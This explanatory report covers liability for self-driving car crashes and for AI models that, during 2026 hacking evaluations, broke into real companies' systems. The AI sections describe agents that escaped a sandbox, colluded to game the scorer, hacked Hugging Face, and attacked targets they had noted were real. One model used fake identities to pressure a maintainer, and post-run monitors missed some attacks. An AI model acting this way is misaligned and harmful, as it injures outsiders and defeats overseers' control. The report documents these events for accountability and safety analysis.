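The DMV has also changed what companies report. For years, testers had to report "disengagements", times when a safety driver took over because of a fault or another concern. A company could reduce that number by making its software slower to hand over control, which might make the car more dangerous. The new rules emphasise system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic.

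### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person was supervising each car. California's DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Uber got a California permit a few months later but kept testing in Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

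The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software did not use her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers had encountered people doing so.

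The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software gave the safety driver no warning during that second. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

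The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed track also found that the system avoided a dummy or slowed the car a great deal.

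The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone.

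Uber used to put two people in each car. In autumn 2017 it switched to one, which let it run more cars, and gave that person both jobs. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the video. In the 11 months to February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that managers had ever checked Vasquez's video. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager.

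Arizona required almost nothing of companies that kept a person in the car. Uber did not have to apply to test there or submit a safety plan. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona without an application or a safety plan.

A permit might not have prevented Herzberg's death. California required safety drivers to be trained and to monitor the car, but Uber already trained its drivers and told them to monitor the car. A permit would have helped only if officials had asked how Uber checked that drivers were watching the road, and what would happen if they weren't. The NTSB recommended that Arizona ask about this before approving tests.

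### Did the blame fall on the nearest human?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Herzberg had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk's office had taken the case because the local prosecutor had once worked with Uber on a road-safety campaign. Her letter did not explain the decision in detail. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

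The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish would call Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for the system's failures, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

The NTSB's findings support only part of this criticism. Vasquez could have done something about the crash, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the investigators called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed that route 73 times with the software driving. Uber relied mainly on a bored person to respond in an emergency, and it had removed two other protections, the second employee and Volvo's automatic braking.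 After the crash it restored both, and its engineers solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's own radars.

These facts would have made a strong negligence case against Uber, since the precautions were affordable and the danger was foreseeable. Uber settled confidentially with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after she died, and no court decided the case. If they had sued, they could not have relied on the NTSB's report, because federal law bars those reports from lawsuits for damages.

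Vasquez took the criminal blame, while Uber compensated the victim's family. Elish's criticism is right about the prosecution but does not account for the compensation. The quick settlement was probably good for the family, but it left other companies testing on public roads without a court ruling on how much care they owed to pedestrians.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had completed all of California's steps by 2023. That August, the utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco. Eight days later, after a series of crashes, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

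On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Cruise's staff did not mention it at the meetings. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had relied on a video to show it, but that a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of the video. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and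 driverless testing, because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The financial penalties came later:

- The utilities commission fined Cruise \$112,500 in June 2024.
- The federal road-safety regulator imposed a \$1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a \$500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it complied with the terms.

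All three concerned what Cruise told the authorities. Proving that a report left something out is much easier than proving that engineers were careless about how a car should behave with a person underneath it. The injured woman had to seek compensation separately, and Cruise reportedly settled with her for between \$8 million and \$12 million. Even the lower figure exceeds the \$5 million of insurance that California requires. General Motors could afford the settlement, but a start-up with only the minimum insurance might not have been able to.

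The fines totaled about \$2.1 million, which was trivial next to the more than \$10 billion General Motors had invested in the business. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It stopped all its driverless cars, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, although it attributed the decision to cost and competition. The power to suspend a permit within weeks is a stronger threat than a fine a year later. But the DMV had relied on Cruise to describe the crash, and it lacked the most important fact for the first days afterward.

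### The verdict against Tesla

A driver-assistance system helps with steering and braking but needs a person to watch the road constantly. The draft rules in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) exclude such systems from the definition of a test vehicle, as earlier rules did. A company can therefore release a driver-assistance system to customers and learn from their driving without any of the three permits. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for six straight years, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*.

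Tesla described the steering feature of its Autopilot system as a "beta". In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. The car went through a stop sign at about 60 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

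McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways, let people use it on other roads and exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm at \$129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share, so Tesla owed

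$$0.33 \times \$129\text{ million} \approx \$42.6\text{ million}$$

The jury added \$200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing the total to about \$243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury held a distracted driver mostly responsible and still held the company responsible for its design, which the criminal case in Arizona could not do. But when a jury assigns most of the fault to an individual, the injured may never collect most of the money. McGee's share came to about \$86 million, far more than most drivers could ever pay.

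Again, the company held the evidence. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find important data from the crash. The plaintiffs hired an expert, which few injured people could afford to do, and the expert recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries passengers in cars with no driver to hold responsible. Since July 2026, police in California who see such a car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours.

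Waymo has the best evidence of safety in the industry. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). That difference is too large, over so many miles, to be due to chance. But Waymo chose which human drivers to compare its cars with, and an average can hide a particular weakness.

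*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo had already taken corrective steps, but its cars kept entering construction zones. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo replied that the incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

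Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

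The freeway ban shows what staged permits can do. The DMV acted before any construction worker was hurt. The January draft of its rules allowed it to act on a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury before an investigation was complete. The DMV also let Waymo's service on city streets continue. The restriction applied to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo could apparently still test on freeways with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect returned Waymo's freeway driving to the first step.

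It is less clear how much the permits contributed to Waymo's safety record. The company had driven more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals by 2023, so it did far more testing than the new rules require. It also began carrying the public in driverless cars around Phoenix in 2020, under Arizona's lighter rules. In 2019 the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether state testing rules improved safety. Waymo may simply have been more careful than Uber in both states.

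The permit process also did not uncover the problem with construction zones before Waymo carried paying passengers on freeways. A road crew can close a lane overnight in a way that no test route included. The January draft of the DMV's rules allows, but does not require, a company's safety case to describe how its tests cover dangers that nobody has identified yet. Officials will probably still learn of some of these dangers from other drivers' videos, as they may have on Highway 280.

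## What happened when AI models under test broke into real systems?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during tests of hacking ability. None of the outsiders had agreed to take part. Testers usually switch off a model's hacking filters for these tests because the filters would hide the ability they want to measure.

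### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents worked in a sealed environment and could get outside material only through an internal store of software packages. On 8 July some of them began using a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. They copied private data and four private code repositories, and gained administrator control of parts of the company's systems. They also used other people's accounts on several outside services.

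The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the research model did most of the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks they could not do. Many of those tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

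OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The package store crashed on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

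### Three developers and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, all in environments built by Irregular, a security firm that AI developers hire to test their models. In each exercise, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

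- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took login details and got into a database of real records. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour until the registry's security system removed it. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
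- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

OpenAI had also used Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, again because of a shared name. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta reported a similar case that week, a day after launching its first coding agent (Osmonbekov, 2026). The News quotes Meta as saying that its model exploited "a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

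In September Anthropic reported a fourth case at the same contractor. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, could not, and broke into outside systems. After finding this case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue that began in a single test scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three cases had a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular did not publish the total number of incidents.

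### AISI and the GitHub users

AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs, with internet access left on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against outside people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

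In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, apart from limited effects in contained conditions, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt.

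AISI reported that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Irregular put its own rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Still, Irregular's figure is not a reliable guide for tests run with internet access.

### Who noticed, and when the victims heard

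The table gives the main dates in 2026 for the best-documented cases.

| Test | Break-in or attack | Who first noticed | When the tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Earliest in April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
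| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | By 4 August |

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

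After the attack, Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacking models ran without their usual safety filters, but when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, those models' filters blocked the material. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead.

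Anthropic could immediately reach only two of its first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents.

Before July, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs contained the three attacks. If a company checks a random 10% of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those six is

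$$1-0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

and the checker would still have to recognise what had happened. Apart from AISI's case, most of these incidents came to light because Hugging Face had good monitoring and OpenAI then went public. Other developers may well have cases that they haven't found.

The testers mostly offered technical help. OpenAI (2026) worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to models for defensive security work. Anthropic helped the companies it could reach to repair the damage. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and warned the users it had contacted. Irregular said it had made sure the affected parties were notified. These first statements do not mention paying anyone.

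### Developer, contractor or public tester?

OpenAI ran its own models in its own environment, so it is the least able to blame anyone else. Agents had already got out through the same package store in May, and by 5 July OpenAI knew that they could take control of the store. From then on, another unknown flaw was a foreseeable risk, even if OpenAI can argue that nobody can fix a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

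The models in Irregular's tests could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, because Irregular had left access on. Its check of the fictional company's name had also missed a real website. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called cutting off access a matter of "basic control measures". This suggests that responsibility lies first with Irregular, the contractor. But Anthropic had told its models, without checking, that they were offline, and had set no limits on where they could search. Anthropic accepts that either company could have caught the mistake by testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs.

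AISI chose to leave internet access on, did not tell the agents what they must not do online, and had no monitor watching the test as it ran. It could not attribute the exposure to a contractor or a containment failure. These choices were common practice, but AISI admits that it did not reconsider them quickly enough as models improved. As the public body running the test, it was therefore responsible for the exposure, although a developer had trained the model that deceived people.

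When a model continues despite signs that its target is real, some responsibility falls on its developer, even if someone else runs the test. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of bounds and unethical but joined it anyway. OpenAI had also rewarded some similar cheating during training without noticing it.

Whoever sets the tasks has a responsibility too. Agents seem more likely to look for forbidden ways to complete a task when the permitted way is blocked. Some of AISI's instructions misled agents into concluding that they could not succeed within the rules, much like ExploitGym's unsolved tasks. Testers can check for this with fairly little effort, but that would not solve the whole problem, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

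### Was it only an operational failure?

In July Anthropic judged its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task. The company reasoned that it had told the models to attack, wrongly told them they were offline, and left them little reason to think a target was real. Its newest model had also stopped once it recognised a real system.

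This explains how the models reached the internet, but it explains much less well why they carried on. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that the target was real, then continued. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the exercise was staged, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

Anthropic tested its July explanation by rerunning the models from points partway through the attacks and changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the internet was real. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

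By 9 September Anthropic had revised its explanation. It now attributed the attacks partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The evidence supports this revision, and Anthropic deserves credit for making it. The strongest evidence for the original explanation still comes from Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often in reruns that hinted it had no authorisation.

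The July judgement also treated the two failures as competing explanations, although the harm required both. A sealed network would have prevented all four break-ins. A model that stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real would have avoided most of the damage, even with internet access. AISI's case supports the second point, because Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in a test that deliberately included internet access. But AISI could not establish when the model believed its surroundings were real.

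In a simulated copy of the exercise, newer models took severely harmful actions less often, but Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they can detect that they are being tested.

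### What the testers changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, shut down the research model and locked away its trained parameters. It also paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. It promised a white paper on standards for such tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets conditions for outsiders who test its unreleased models without the usual hacking filters. By default, the tests must run offline. Testers should confirm that the environment is sealed and the task solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and watch each run live. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. AISI is adding live monitoring too, and its staff must now justify any internet access.

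Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too treated the model's argument that everything was simulated as correct. The monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this kind of behaviour. Keeping every test offline would be safer for outsiders, but Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may understate how much a model could help them.

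All three testers asked METR for an outside review. For the OpenAI case, two METR staff and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company without payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The reviewers focused on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. Their report therefore cannot settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June, which is an important question in judging how careless the company was.

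Anthropic agreed to a longer review, initially of eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the attacks. In October, it gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

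## Who is liable when a private test harms an outsider?

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC considered it the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI's agents had not hacked LASST, and LASST is not seeking damages. Hugging Face, which had to clean up after the attack, has not sued.

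### The complaint

LASST filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and of introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for viruses and similar code.

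California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a hacked computer, or of the data on it, sue for damages. LASST owns neither, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law if the plaintiff lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, and that it has given three briefings.

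California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from the California Medical Association, whose staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. But the court required the spending to serve the group's existing mission and to be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that LASST briefs people about dangerous technology anyway. Federal courts would probably be less receptive, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money on a problem.

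LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It could not have won damages under the Unfair Competition Law, which gives private plaintiffs only court orders and the return of money or property. The order might achieve little, since after an accident OpenAI would usually reply that it did not know. LASST's other request could matter more. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST wants the court to ban unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. LASST complains that OpenAI disabled safeguards, gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and left outsiders to bear the consequences.

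An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit". The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, and the first argument will probably be about whether LASST can sue.

### The excuse that California abolished

LASST's complaint also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The legislator who wrote it was thinking partly of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), but the wording also covers agents under test.

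Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban on this defense "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim. The anti-hacking law requires knowledge, so OpenAI could deny that part of LASST's case by arguing that none of its staff knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, and the ban would allow this.

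OpenAI may also argue that the section does not apply. It covers harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", and LASST's harm is the time its own staff decided to spend. Hugging Face would not have this problem as a plaintiff.

So LASST has to show what people at OpenAI knew. Lotz quotes its claim that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". They knew by early July that agents had reached the internet and taken over the package store. But knowing that agents can get out is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular company. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Before restarting the test, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found. Restarting may have been careless, but it doesn't look much like deliberate avoidance.

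### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action "at this time". Two days later he called on policymakers to think about the legal framework for this kind of risk, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, Bot Mutiny reports.

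Hugging Face may have decided not to sue OpenAI because OpenAI helped with the investigation and the two companies work in the same small industry. In September, Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for \$13 billion (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had announced its decision a month earlier, so the deal alone cannot explain it, but the deal probably makes a lawsuit less likely. Hugging Face still has time to sue, because the federal anti-hacking law allows two years for a civil claim and California's allows three.

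State officials may be more persistent. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion and said it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). The findings of these investigations could help a later plaintiff, who would otherwise depend on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

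### Hacking laws and intent

If Hugging Face sued, it could try the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets the victim of a computer break-in claim compensation, usually if it lost at least \$5,000 in a year. A forensic investigation alone would cost more than that. But the Act requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally, and no human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the agents' conduct would probably break the Act if a human had done it.

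A court could try to attribute the agents' intentions to OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues found agents reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. But Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP in eNCA's article that courts have never had to find intent in anything nonhuman and are probably not ready to.

A court could instead look for intent in the person who started the agents. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares this to ordering a dog to attack someone. The dog cannot form a criminal intent, so the law uses the owner's. The comparison works for a criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank, but OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. Anthropic's tests at Irregular fit the comparison better, because the model had orders to attack a company by name. However, the people who gave the order believed the company was fictional, so they did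 not intend to enter a real company's computers.

Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because the company would have to be at least reckless. He describes this as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway, which is a demanding standard for recklessness. Congress also ruled out one possible alternative, since the Act does not allow civil suits for the negligent design of software. OpenAI would say that Hugging Face was complaining about exactly that.

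British law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally when you know you lack authorisation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether releasing a system negligently or recklessly should also be an offence.

### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence does not have to prove that anyone meant to hack it. A California statute, quoted in the Legislature's analysis of section 1714.46, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

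On carelessness, Hugging Face would have a good case. OpenAI had repeated warnings and restarted the test two days after taking the package store offline. Learned Hand's formula suggests how a jury might think about it. Say another week's pause would have cost OpenAI \$500,000, and a break-in would cost outsiders \$2 million. The pause was then worth its cost if the chance of a break-in was above

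$$\frac{\$500{,}000}{\$2{,}000{,}000} = 25\%$$

The figures are invented, but the agents had already got out at least once, so a jury could reasonably think the chance was higher than that.

OpenAI could reply that the flaw was unknown and that no tester had seen an attack like this before. Tokson calls the standard of care for such tests "a bit unwritten". But OpenAI's defense gets weaker with every incident, and Calo points out that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". If a developer's agents escape through an unknown flaw in 2027, the developer will have to explain why it relied on a single barrier.

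The type of loss could be a bigger obstacle. American courts usually don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss without an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied a neighbourhood near Los Angeles. The court worried that otherwise there would be no clear limit on who could claim. Hugging Face would argue that the agents damaged its property, since it had to rebuild machines. It would have more trouble claiming for private data that the agents only copied. Companies that only paused work while they checked whether they were affected would probably get nothing.

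This rule does not bar a claim by the cyclist whom the clinic's patient hit, because he has a broken leg. But the clinic was treating the patient and had no relationship with the cyclist, and American courts disagree about whether a doctor can be liable to someone in his position. In 2002 Hawaii's Supreme Court held that a doctor could be liable to someone hit by a patient who fainted at the wheel, if the doctor had failed to warn the patient about the drug. In 2012 Connecticut's Supreme Court refused to make doctors liable to other road users for a similar failure to warn. Neither case involved a clinic trying out new software, and the cyclist could argue that a clinic that chooses to experiment should owe a duty of care to more people than a doctor giving routine care.

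### Could OpenAI answer for its agents as an employer?

Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by eNCA, argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

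Unlike software, an employee is a legal person who can commit a wrong, and the employer is liable for that wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. Despite the name, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, and Section 1714.46 does not make it one.

The rule on employers still helps a plaintiff who can show that a human was careless. The people on call who advised that the test could continue were presumably employees, and if they were careless, OpenAI is liable for the harm that resulted. But the plaintiff still has to prove negligence.

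### Dangerous activities and unsold products

Strict liability applies to some activities, such as blasting with explosives, because they are dangerous even when done carefully. American courts generally ask whether the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off are uncommon, but they mostly threaten data and money rather than causing physical harm. The developer can also argue that reasonable care would have removed the risk, for example by disconnecting the test from the internet.

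The easier it was to prevent the escape, the stronger the plaintiff's negligence claim and the weaker the case for strict liability. If agents keep escaping carefully sealed environments, courts may begin to treat such tests more like blasting, which carries strict liability. Tokson notes that some people already want strict liability for an agent that escapes and causes damage.

A product liability claim would fit Hugging Face's case even less well. OpenAI had not supplied its research model to anyone, and American product liability law does not normally cover purely financial loss. The cyclist has a stronger product liability claim, because the supplier provided its software to the clinic and California has let injured bystanders use these rules since 1969. He would still have to persuade the court that the software is a product and that the free trial counts as distribution.

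### The developer and the testing firm

When a developer hires a firm to run its tests, their contract can determine who pays in the end. It might require the testing firm to cover the developer's losses, cap what the firm owes, or make it buy insurance. None of this binds the victim, who never signed the contract and can sue both companies.

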